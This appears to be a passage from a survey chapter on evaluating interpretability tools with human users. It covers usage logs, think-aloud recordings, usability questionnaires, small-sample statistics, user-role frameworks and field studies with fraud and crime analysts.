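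The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, recruited online. Their three tasks took about 17 minutes in total. They picked an attribute and named the group that fared worst on it, set the weights to match their own idea of fairness, and looked for other attributes that might explain the disadvantage. They took a nine-question test of objective understanding before and after the tasks, answering six of the questions in their own words. Afterwards, they also rated how well they understood the system.

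Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 named an attribute, such as "gender", instead of a group, such as women. Eight gave answers that were vague in other ways, and only four named the wrong group. The task therefore tested how precisely people worded their answers as well as whether they could spot the bias.

Time on task was the best predictor of success (p = 0.011). Test scores from before and after the tasks did not predict it, and neither did participants' ratings of their own understanding or mental workload. With five candidate predictors, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would put the p-value for time just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper calls time the only significant predictor, but also reports that successful participants were younger (p = 0.020).

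The experiment did not assign people to short or long sessions, so it cannot establish that spending longer with the tool improves answers. Careful people may both take longer and answer better, and someone who types only "gender" finishes sooner than someone who specifies a group. Verheyden and colleagues do recommend repeated sessions, and they saw early confusion between attributes and groups clear up as people went on.

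Finding the right group also required little understanding, because the dashboard displays the groups with the worst scores. The median score on the test of objective understanding rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% after them, a small but statistically significant gain. Most participants were still far from understanding the measures they had used to find the answer.

### Why the clicks predicted nothing

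Usage logs from FairAware did not correlate with objective understanding, subjective understanding or mental workload. Verheyden and colleagues attribute this to curiosity and confusion producing the same hovers and clicks, as in the example with six users. Participants' comments fit this. One had been confused about what a measure was comparing until they hovered over it and read the explanation. The log would record that hover the same way as an idle one.

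The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, because nobody sorted the hovers by whether users were curious or confused. The study also had only 70 participants. A sample that size gives a good chance of detecting correlations of about 0.33 or stronger, so the study could have missed a weak link between clicks and understanding.

People's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, so the ratings would have been a poor substitute for the test. The ratings were much more closely correlated with people's familiarity with fairness measures (0.51), which had no clear link to their test scores.

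The test also had a weakness, because how a question was asked affected who seemed to understand. Before the tasks, 40 people picked the correct multiple-choice definition of one of the fairness measures. Sixteen of them scored zero when the next question asked them to explain the measure in their own words, even though they could still see the first question and its options.

People's opinions of a tool can differ greatly from how they use it, as happened with the causal graph. Verheyden and colleagues had built the graph for the third task, finding what might explain a disadvantage, but only ten of the 70 participants used it for that. Seven people called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for its task, and two others could not read it correctly on the test. Five people who said the graph was hard to interpret read it correctly.

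HR employees and job seekers did not differ significantly on any of the main measures, including mental workload. But 16 of the 35 job seekers wrote that they felt overwhelmed, compared with two of the 35 HR employees. (The paper gives a total of 22, but its counts for the two groups add up to 18. Even if the missing four were all HR employees, the difference would still be 16 to 6.) The comments showed a difference in experience that did not appear in the logs or the scores.

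### Opening examples and finding problems

Coverage, the number of different examples a person opens, seems more meaningful than a count of clicks because someone who opens more examples has more chances to find a fault. Hossain and colleagues measured coverage when they compared ExCritique, their interactive tool for inspecting an AI model's explanations, with a spreadsheet. Participants opened an average of 6.25 examples with ExCritique and 5.56 with the spreadsheet, a small difference with a 95% confidence interval of −0.71 to 2.09.

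Participants reported more problems when using the interactive tool, flagging about 39% of the examples they opened, compared with 30% in the spreadsheet. The two versions would have seemed equivalent if Hossain and colleagues had logged only coverage.

However, nobody confirmed that the flags were correct. The instructions also encouraged people to look for examples with extreme or conflicting scores, which ExCritique's filters are designed to find, so some of the extra flags may mark unusual scores rather than bad explanations.

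Hossain and colleagues suggest that people found suspicious cases faster with ExCritique, which would have left more time to analyze each one. The counts can't confirm this or rule it out. People averaged 96 seconds per example with ExCritique (ten minutes divided by 6.25 examples) and 108 seconds with the spreadsheet, but both figures combine searching, reading and talking. Logging dwell time on each example separately from the time between examples would be a better test.

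### Explanations that people barely looked at

Spillner and colleagues studied how the format of an explanation affects trust, and assumed that participants would read the explanations. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written text.

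In part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The quick decisions were at least as accurate as the slow ones, although the researchers had at first thought that hardly anyone took the task seriously.

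| Time taken over the final choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2–5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5–20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

The slowest decisions were the least accurate, perhaps because hard cases take longer. This is another reason a long dwell time may not show that someone looked at a case carefully.

The quick decisions could have been accurate even if people didn't take in the explanations. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so someone who ignored every explanation and always followed its suggestion would have done about as well as the average participant, whose final choices were 72.3% correct.

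Participants had a sensible reason to skim the explanations. In every trial with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, and the case was the easiest of the set. Across the whole study, participants made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. They seem to have read explanations mainly when the suggestion surprised them. A data scientist whose plots match their expectations may also skim them, which would be a problem when the expectation and the data are both wrong.

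Format affected time even more. People took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three formats presented the same kind of information. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that much of the extra time was probably spent reading. The bar charts and texts also came from a second round that used a different AI of equal accuracy, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a designer who wanted a longer dwell time could get it by writing longer explanations.

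People spent the most time on the explanation formats that persuaded them most, but the persuasion did not always help them. Text explanations led people with no experience of AI to give up a wrong first choice in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right, but also to give up a correct first choice in 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong. They had spent longer on these explanations and become more willing to follow the AI, but were hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

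### Pairing logs with speech

Researchers can learn why people act as they do by recording what they say while they work. In *Charting EDA*, Wootton, Fox and colleagues did this with 13 people who regularly explore data in notebooks for work. The participants studied ordinary datasets rather than explanations of a model, but they used the same kind of notebook in which many data scientists use SHAP. Each person thought aloud during two analyses of about 25 minutes each, first with static charts and then with interactive ones.

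The software logged when people ran code, scrolled, selected data in a chart or held the pointer over any output. Two researchers then sorted each remark in the recordings by type and linked it to the chart or table the person was using. Their labels agreed closely on a sample of 100 remarks.

Hover time did indicate which outputs people got something from. The 20% of outputs with the most hover time accounted for 79% of all hover time and 75% of people's spoken observations. This link is partly a result of the method, because people tend to point at a chart while they talk about it, and the researchers used mouse movements to decide which chart a remark referred to. They also did not grade the observations, so a mistaken remark counted as much as a correct one.

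The recordings were most useful where the log alone would have been misleading. One participant returned to the same chart 35 times in a single session. The chart showed how strongly each pair of features was related, and the participant was using it to decide what to examine next. They picked the feature most closely tied to the outcome, examined it in other charts, and came back to choose another. In a log, those repeated visits could have looked like difficulty understanding the chart.

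Charts and tables that covered every feature at once prompted remarks about what to do next at five times the rate of other outputs. The charts that people revisited more than ten times were often overviews of this kind, used for planning.

A frequently used feature can be nearly useless. Participants used panning and zooming 16 times, but only once did this reveal something that would have been hard to find otherwise. Even that participant found the movement disorienting and asked whether they could turn it off. A product team that saw only the usage counts might have kept the feature.

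The method takes a lot of work, since the researchers needed eight rounds of coding to agree on their categories for just 26 sessions. It also reintroduces the effects of thinking aloud, which Wootton and colleagues warn may impose a structure on thoughts that would otherwise be more fluid. They also had to exclude some volunteers who could not think aloud intelligibly or did not know enough Python.

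Users can also spend the same share of their time on a tool but use it differently. Naqvi and colleagues found this with experts and novices using SHAP, and they needed recordings to see the difference.

### Finding non-use and choosing what to ask

Logs are more reliable evidence that people did not use something than that they did, because people can open an explanation without reading it but cannot learn from one they never opened. This applies only to material that users have to open. They can read a static plot already on the screen without touching the mouse, so a lack of hovers is weak evidence that they ignored it.

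Ha and colleagues showed in 2020 how much non-use can matter. They built a map that adapts to its user. When someone clicked on several Mexican restaurants, for example, the software predicted an interest in Mexican food and moved the markers for similar restaurants in front of any that covered them. The researchers recruited 200 people online to explore two maps, one of 2,915 restaurants in Toronto and one of 1,951 crimes in St. Louis. Only one of the maps adapted to the user.

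The adaptive map made no detectable difference because it had very little data on most participants. The software learned only from clicks, and the logs showed that people clicked on an average of nine restaurants and seven crimes. They preferred to hover, because hovering already displayed most of the details.

In a second study with another 200 people, Ha and colleagues removed the hover display, so users had to click to see any details. The average number of clicks rose to 40 on the Toronto map and 23 on the St. Louis map, but a minority of heavy users raised the averages, and 110 of the 200 participants still clicked on fewer than five points. The results were again inconclusive.

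Without the logs, the researchers might have concluded that adaptive maps do not help. The logs showed that most people never used this one in a way that let it adapt. This distinction matters as much for interpretability tools. In the 2026 study of FairAware, people rarely used the causal graph, so the third task reveals little about whether such graphs help people who consult them. It does show that people did not consult the graph when they had a reason to.

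Researchers can also use logs to choose which moments to ask participants about. Suppose a log from the exercise with the census data shows that someone opened the age curve, moved the pointer back to 38 four times, and then approved the model. They may have suspected missing values and dismissed the idea, or made up a story about 38-year-olds. The researcher can play back that minute of the recording and ask what the participant was thinking, which is quicker than reviewing the whole session and doesn't interrupt the work.

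*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) uses a similar method to study people who check an AI agent's changes to a spreadsheet. The software logs how many problems people find and fix and how often they use its editing and question buttons. After each task, participants explain aloud what the agent did and why. Explaining afterward doesn't slow them down or change how they do that task, but they may have forgotten some of their reasons. The researchers measure depth of understanding by counting the coded segments in each explanation, which may favor talkative people.

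Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting questions that test understanding inside the tool. A small window could display a question, such as whether the overall fairness score would rise, fall or stay the same if one group's balance got worse, and then show a short explanation to anyone who answered wrong. Unlike hovers, the answers would measure understanding directly. But Spillner and colleagues point out that testing people on explanations may prompt them to read more closely, so a study of such a tool would need a comparison group that never sees the questions.

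## Usability ratings and user satisfaction

Asking people what they think of a tool takes less work than testing what they learned from it, and some evaluations of new interpretability tools rely almost entirely on users' opinions. Ratings can show that people find a tool slow, confusing or unpleasant, but they are unreliable evidence of understanding. Satisfied users performed better than dissatisfied ones, worse, or about the same, depending on the study and the question.

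### What the questionnaires ask

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996, consists of ten statements that alternate between praise and criticism. The first three are that the person would like to use the system often, found it unnecessarily complex, and thought it was easy to use. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If *x*ᵢ is the answer to statement *i*, the score is

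$$\text{SUS}=2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-x_i)\right]$$

Someone who answers 4 to every odd statement and 2 to every even one gets 3 points per answer, or 30 points in total, for a score of 75. Someone who answers 4 to every statement, positive or negative, scores 50.

Scores on the System Usability Scale run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026) gives about 68 as the usual reference for an average system, so 75 is only moderately good. *Avenir-UX* (2026) describes a finer grading scale based on 446 studies and more than 5,000 responses.

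None of the ten statements is about whether the user reached a correct conclusion. The ninth is about feeling confident, so a user who feels confident in a wrong conclusion raises the tool's score.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, measures workload. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by how much each factor mattered to the person. The performance rating is also subjective, because people judge for themselves how well they did.

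Workload can also drop because the task changes. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants reported less mental effort and frustration when they moved from labelling data by hand to drawing conclusions with AI help. But the two tasks were different and everyone did them in the same order, so the results don't establish that the AI caused the drop.

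In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave two other questionnaires, one on explanations and one on trust, to users of DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, for example that the explanations contain enough detail, seem complete, and let the user judge when to trust the model. The Trust in Automation questionnaire covers whether people can predict the system's behavior and feel confident relying on it. One of its statements, "I usually tend to trust automated systems", describes the person more than the tool. A high trust score is also a good result only if the model is trustworthy.

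### Four recent evaluations

Evaluations of DashAI and three other recent tools show how differently researchers use usability ratings. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that puts SHAP, LIME and a model's decision rules side by side so that users can see where they disagree. *AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) presents AnomalyExplainer, a chatbot that flags suspicious entries in computer logs and explains them in text and plots. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary dashboard with a chatbot that answers questions about an energy forecasting model.

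| Tool | Participants | What they rated | Did researchers check answers against a truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XALIGN | 3 experts | Understanding, finding important features, avoiding over-trust, future use | No scores reported for the interpretation tasks |
| DashAI | 10 novices, 10 experts | Satisfaction with explanations, trust, usability | No |
| AnomalyExplainer | 13 people, mostly in technical jobs | Ease of use, trust, helpfulness of text and plots | No |
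| Explainability Assistant | 3 energy specialists | Ease of use, trust, understanding, future use | Yes, five answers per person with each tool |

All three XALIGN participants agreed that the display would help them avoid over-trusting a model, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The other two were unsure. The answers about over-trust are participants' forecasts of their own behavior. A direct test would be to show people some faulty model predictions and count how many they accept with and without the display.

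Abarca and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 100% on DashAI's explanation tasks. Participants succeeded at a task with a plot if they displayed the explanation and interpreted it aloud, even if their interpretation was wrong. P9, who saw the spike at 38 and said it "makes sense", would have succeeded by this standard. The study also split these tasks between two groups of ten, so a rate of 80% means eight people succeeded.

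One of DashAI's best ratings is hard to interpret. The median participant strongly agreed that the explanations "show me how accurate [the model] is", but none of the three kinds of plot is designed to show this. One ranks features by how much worse the model does when their values are shuffled, one shows how the prediction varies with a single feature, and the third is a SHAP plot. Participants may have been thinking of the models' results, which they had looked at in an earlier task. The paper's summary makes a different claim, that novices rated the explanations themselves as accurate.

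Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved people's confidence in the system. But every participant saw explanations and answered the trust questions only afterwards, so there was nothing to compare their confidence with.

Ten of the 13 participants in the AnomalyExplainer study found the chatbot easy or very easy to use, and seven said they somewhat trusted its predictions. The model had missed 9% of the anomalies in the researchers' own test, but nobody asked the participants to find a missed anomaly or recognize a false alarm, so it is impossible to say whether they trusted the model too much or too little. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that the explanations helped users understand anomalies better, but they base this on the users' own opinions.

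Krjutškov and colleagues did check whether answers were correct. Their three specialists got 14 of 15 right with the dashboard and 15 of 15 with the chatbot. The ratings differed far more. All three specialists gave the chatbot the maximum of 5 for "would use again", but they gave the dashboard between 2 and 4.

However, everyone used the dashboard first, then answered the same five questions about a different case with the chatbot, so they already knew what to look for. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the chatbot's results. Most of the questions also only required looking something up, such as the predicted value or the feature that contributed most. Someone could answer all of these correctly without considering whether the forecast was believable.

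### When three out of three users agree

Unanimous agreement sounds convincing, but with three people it is weak evidence about anyone else. If a share *p* of all users would agree with a statement, the chance that three randomly chosen users all agree is *p*³. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* so low that this chance would be under 2.5%, so its lower limit is

$$p^3=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\sqrt[3]{0.025}\approx 0.29$$

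If three out of three participants agree, the result is compatible with anywhere from 29% to 100% of users agreeing. Even with ten out of ten, the lower limit is 69%. Ten of 13 people found AnomalyExplainer easy to use, which gives a confidence interval of about 46% to 95%.

These calculations assume that participants are a random sample of users, which they rarely are. People who volunteer to try a new tool may be more interested in it than most users, and may want to be polite to the researchers who built it.

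Average usability scores from small studies are also imprecise. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting patterns inside a model that classifies text. Five PhD students gave it System Usability Scale (SUS) scores of 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75. The average is 79, which counts as "Good" on a published scale of adjectives, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 88.

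### Do satisfied users perform better?

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), participants who trusted an AI and its explanations more tended to be worse at judging whether its answers were correct. The 136 participants each saw eight of the AI's answers to questions about short texts. Depending on their group, they were given highlighted words in the text, a written explanation, or no explanation. They did not know that half of the answers were wrong.

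Among the 106 people who saw explanations, performance correlated negatively with satisfaction (−0.25), trust in the AI (−0.38) and how helpful people found the explanations (−0.26). Across all groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones.

People least liked the explanations from integrated gradients, a standard method for calculating which words mattered to a model. Those who saw these explanations judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 79% for those who saw no highlighting and 72% for those who saw words highlighted by other people. These differences could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the more popular human highlighting helped.

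The negative correlations depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. One user might accept every answer, while a skeptic catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 10% of the right ones. When half of the AI's answers are right, the trusting user scores 50% and the skeptic 85%. When 95% are right, the trusting user scores 95% and the skeptic 89.5%. With the same two users, trust would correlate negatively with performance in the first case and positively in the second.

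Skepticism may have helped some people notice the AI's mistakes, or it may have been a result of noticing them. People rated their trust and satisfaction at the end, when those who had noticed mistakes had good reason to give low ratings.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a later study of AI-assisted fact-checking, helps to explain how trust could do harm. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and less likely to use the underlying evidence. The correlation between trust and use of evidence was −0.29, so trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

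In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Their 189 participants learned to choose the best age for each person to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation.

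| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test, in years |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| None | 2.87 |

The useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the empty ones, but people were equally satisfied with the AI when it gave either kind (the test counted differences of up to half a point on a seven-point scale as equal). A survey alone would not have shown this difference in usefulness. In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations also raised people's scores without significantly changing their survey answers.

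Yet some ratings in the pension study did track performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39 with error), as did those who thought the explanations had helped them (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI itself was unrelated to error (−0.07).

Participants in the pension study saw their errors after every test case, before they filled in the survey, while participants in the 2024 experiment never learned whether their judgments were right. This may explain why the two results seem opposite. One survey statement was that the practice section had "prepared me well for the test section", and anyone who knew they had just done badly would naturally disagree. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that these ratings reflected how well people had done more than which explanations they had received.

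*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people significantly more confident but no more accurate. Participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation.

Other studies of subjective and objective understanding are just as mixed. FairAware's users were poor judges of how well they understood it, and in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings tracked performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In the 2024 experiment on satisficing, lower usability ratings coincided with slightly more of one type of correct answer. A rating therefore can't replace a test unless researchers have shown that the two agree for the same tool, users and task.

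### What ratings and small studies are good for

Developers of new tools can reasonably reply that they were not trying to measure understanding. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, for example, call their study formative, meaning that its purpose was to improve the design. Usability also matters because even good explanations can't help people who refuse to use the tool.

Small studies suit this purpose because a serious fault needs to trip up only one participant to be noticed. If a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants meets it is

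$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A test with three participants has an 87.5% chance of revealing a fault that affects half of all users, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how common that fault is. It would also probably miss rarer problems, since a fault that affects one user in ten has only a 27% chance of appearing.

AnomalyExplainer, for example, found such faults in its plots, which seven of the 13 participants either did not use or did not find useful. Participants commented that the plots timed out or displayed stray web code instead of a picture, and one wrote, "More guidance is needed". A benchmark score for the explanations would have missed these problems because it would not have measured whether the plots reached the screen.

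Comments were more useful than scores in the other studies too. SAEfarer's average score of 79 did not show its developers what to change. In interviews, the students asked to see whole texts because they could not tell from short snippets whether the model was wrong or the text had the wrong label. One student called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure" but thought the patterns it displayed were not very good. XALIGN's participants wanted to compare the model's possible predictions side by side, so the developers added a tab for that but have not tested it.

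Researchers go wrong when they use the same ratings to claim that a tool improves understanding. They could often avoid this by checking a few of the participants' answers. *VERA* (2026), which describes a dashboard for reviewing safety and performance tests of language models, compares participants' answers with an answer key. Ten participants, nearly all AI researchers, got 27 of 60 answers right from the raw files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Participants still got 30% of the answers wrong with the dashboard, which a satisfaction survey could not have revealed. The DashAI researchers could have checked understanding without new questions, by grading the interpretations of the plots that participants had already given aloud.

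## Testing with every group that relies on a tool

Most of the people in these studies were data scientists or online volunteers. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues called for similar studies with every group that relies on an interpretability tool or on the model it explains. Their reasons are good, but a full experiment with every group would be expensive, and some groups have too few members for one. It is more realistic to run a small study with each group and save the large experiments for groups whose misreadings would do the most harm.

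### The argument

Kaur and colleagues call for testing with every group in a single sentence and cite earlier work in support. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasoning. People who deal with a model differ in their goals, their knowledge and the actions open to them, so they need different things from an explanation. Researchers should therefore test explanations with the intended users doing the intended task.

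A plot that helps a data scientist find a fault in a model may be useless to a loan officer or a loan applicant. Suppose a bank uses the income model from the census exercise, with its false spike at 38, to help decide on loans. A data scientist who sees the spike can check the records and retrain the model. A loan officer can do neither, and needs to know whether to overrule the model for a 38-year-old applicant. A rejected 37-year-old might challenge the decision after learning that an otherwise identical applicant aged 38 would have got the loan.

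Success with data scientists is not enough to establish that a tool will succeed with loan officers, but the two groups' results may not differ. Both might misread the same axis label in the same way, for example, and then the second test would reveal nothing new. How many groups to test depends on how much they differ and on what each test costs.

### Who the groups are

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies and sorts the people involved with a model into three roles. Builders design and test the model. Breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for problems in it using knowledge that builders may lack. Consumers, such as physicians and bank representatives, use its output to make decisions.

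People in these roles can want different things from the same explanation. According to interviewees who worked in banking, the bank's representatives are often more eager than the customer to know why the model turned down a loan. They want to grant more loans, so they look for a change that would get a refused loan approved. An auditor wants to know whether the refusal was legal. In healthcare, one data scientist had learned that a list of the ten most important features is of little use to doctors who can't act on any of them.

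Nearly all the interviewees built models or supported people who did, so much of what Hong and colleagues report about consumers is second-hand. Builders may be wrong about what loan officers want, which is a reason to test the tools with loan officers.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier framework with finer distinctions. It defines six roles and applies them to examples such as a loan application. One person can have more than one role.

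| Role | In a loan application | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers or an outside firm | How to improve the system |
| Operator | Staff who deal with the applicant | Whether they have entered the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the rules for decisions | Whether the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the lender decided as it did, and how to change or challenge that |
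| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | How the system uses their data |
| Examiner | Financial regulators | Whether the system complies with the rules |

Tomsett and colleagues derived the roles from discussion and earlier literature, not from observing people. Their most useful point for testing is that the roles' goals can conflict. An applicant wants to know what would lower their risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who know this will manipulate their scores. An explanation could therefore fail the lender because it succeeds with applicants, and an overall usability score could not show whether such a tool is good.

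Sorting users by role can also mislead. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a role mixes up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient can both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they know very different things. Someone with no training in machine learning may be the first to recognize an error from experience, though people often treat debugging as a developer's job.

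Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (how to use the tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs can be long-term goals, such as understanding a model, objectives, such as contesting a decision, or specific tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

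A researcher using this scheme to study the bank's model might recruit people who know lending well, have never used SHAP, and must decide whether to rely on one prediction, rather than "experts". This more specific description also makes it easier to judge who else the results might apply to.

### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Jesus and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which specialists used explanations in their own line of work. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 past orders from a large online retailer and had to accept or decline each one. A model had already given every order a risk score. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts saw only orders the model was unsure about.

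They first saw only the order details, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation listing the six features that most affected the score. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same three analysts and the same set of orders, shuffled so that no analyst got an order they had seen before. They made it more realistic in three main ways:

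- About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. Jesus and colleagues had raised the share to 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.

They also used 500 orders in each condition, up from 200 or 300, and added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

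| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
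| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts.

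### What changed the result

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. In 2022, an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated what each mistake costs. With the values they chose, partly on the analysts' advice, the share of revenue lost is

$$\frac{3\times\text{value of fraud approved}+0.8\times\text{value of good orders declined}}{4\times\text{value of all good orders}}$$

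The 4 stands for the order itself plus future business from that customer worth three times as much. Declining a good order costs 0.8 times its value, assuming that half of such customers give up the purchase (0.5) and one in ten take their future business elsewhere (0.1 × 3).

In a hypothetical set of 100 orders of $100 each, 15 are fraudulent and the possible revenue is $34,000. An analyst who approves every order is 85% accurate and loses $4,500, or 13.2% of that revenue. Another analyst, who catches ten of the frauds and declines 15 good orders, is 80% accurate but loses only $2,700, or 7.9%.

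The score raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points in 2022 without significantly reducing the loss, because analysts who had it declined fewer good orders but caught about the same share of the fraud. Missed fraud costs more than a declined good order.

The realistic fraud rate explains part of the difference between the two studies. Analysts used to seeing little fraud may approve too many orders when half are fraudulent. By a rough calculation from the published error rates, if only 15% of their orders had been fraudulent, the 2021 analysts would have been about 77% accurate with the details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy would then have been slightly higher with explanations than with the details alone, instead of lower as it was in the 2021 study.

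But the score would still have looked harmful, so the arithmetic effect of the fraud rate can't explain the whole reversal. The analysts may have behaved differently because they expected more fraud, had the option to escalate or had more practice. The 2021 drop in accuracy could also be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.08, which counted as significant only because the study used a threshold of 0.10. Amarasinghe and colleagues made all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

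The studies disagree less about the explanations themselves than they seem to, because neither gives good evidence that explanations improved the analysts' decisions. Jesus and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy over the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that this earlier study credited explanations with a statistically significant gain.

The 2022 average times include an estimated ten minutes of a senior colleague's time for every order that an analyst escalated. With the score, analysts escalated 2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Escalations account for only about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added, so the analysts themselves spent most of that extra time. They also saw SHAP before any other kind of explanation, and may have become quicker at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the fake ones.

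The study also cannot rule out that explanations did harm. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. None of these drops was statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of that size.

The fake explanations give the clearest evidence about ratings. Analysts rated them much lower than the real ones, but their decisions were about as good with either. They were "sure" of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Their preferences may also have been unstable. LIME was their least favorite method in 2021 but got the highest ratings for confidence and quality of information in 2022. However, the two questionnaires asked different things, and ratings tended to rise as the 2022 experiment went on.

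Interviews afterwards suggested why the explanations made so little difference. One analyst stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result, while another carefully double-checked them. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, and to see the important details in one window without scrolling. Testing SHAP with data scientists would have missed this, because they don't have a queue of orders to clear.

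### Crime analysts and control-room operators

Specialists can also notice faults that a tool's developers have missed. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offenses committed by the same person. The analysts' new tool ranks past crimes by how likely they are to be linked to the current case. It shades five features, such as distance and similarity of method, by how much each contributed to the ranking. A radar plot, which gives each feature its own spoke, compares selected crimes in more detail.

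During the sessions, participants pointed out that the radar plot showed incorrect data. The team had tested the model's predictions extensively, and senior staff had approved the design of the display, but nobody caught the error until people who knew the cases used the tool. Woodhams and colleagues had to discard all their results about the plot. As with AnomalyExplainer's broken plots, a benchmark score for the explanations would probably not have revealed the error.

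The analysts also treated the ranking with some caution. They looked most at the case number, which they needed to look up the crime in other databases. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened a separate table of the offenders' behavior at least ten times. This table did not depend on the AI, and in 260 of 279 openings they compared the current case with just one other crime.

These habits suggest that the analysts checked the AI's suggestions, but they don't show that the checks worked. Each list of 20 crimes contained at least one that really was linked to the current case, so the researchers could have counted how often analysts found it. Instead, they reported eye movements, clicks, ratings and comments. The ratings were high for ease of use and mixed for usefulness.

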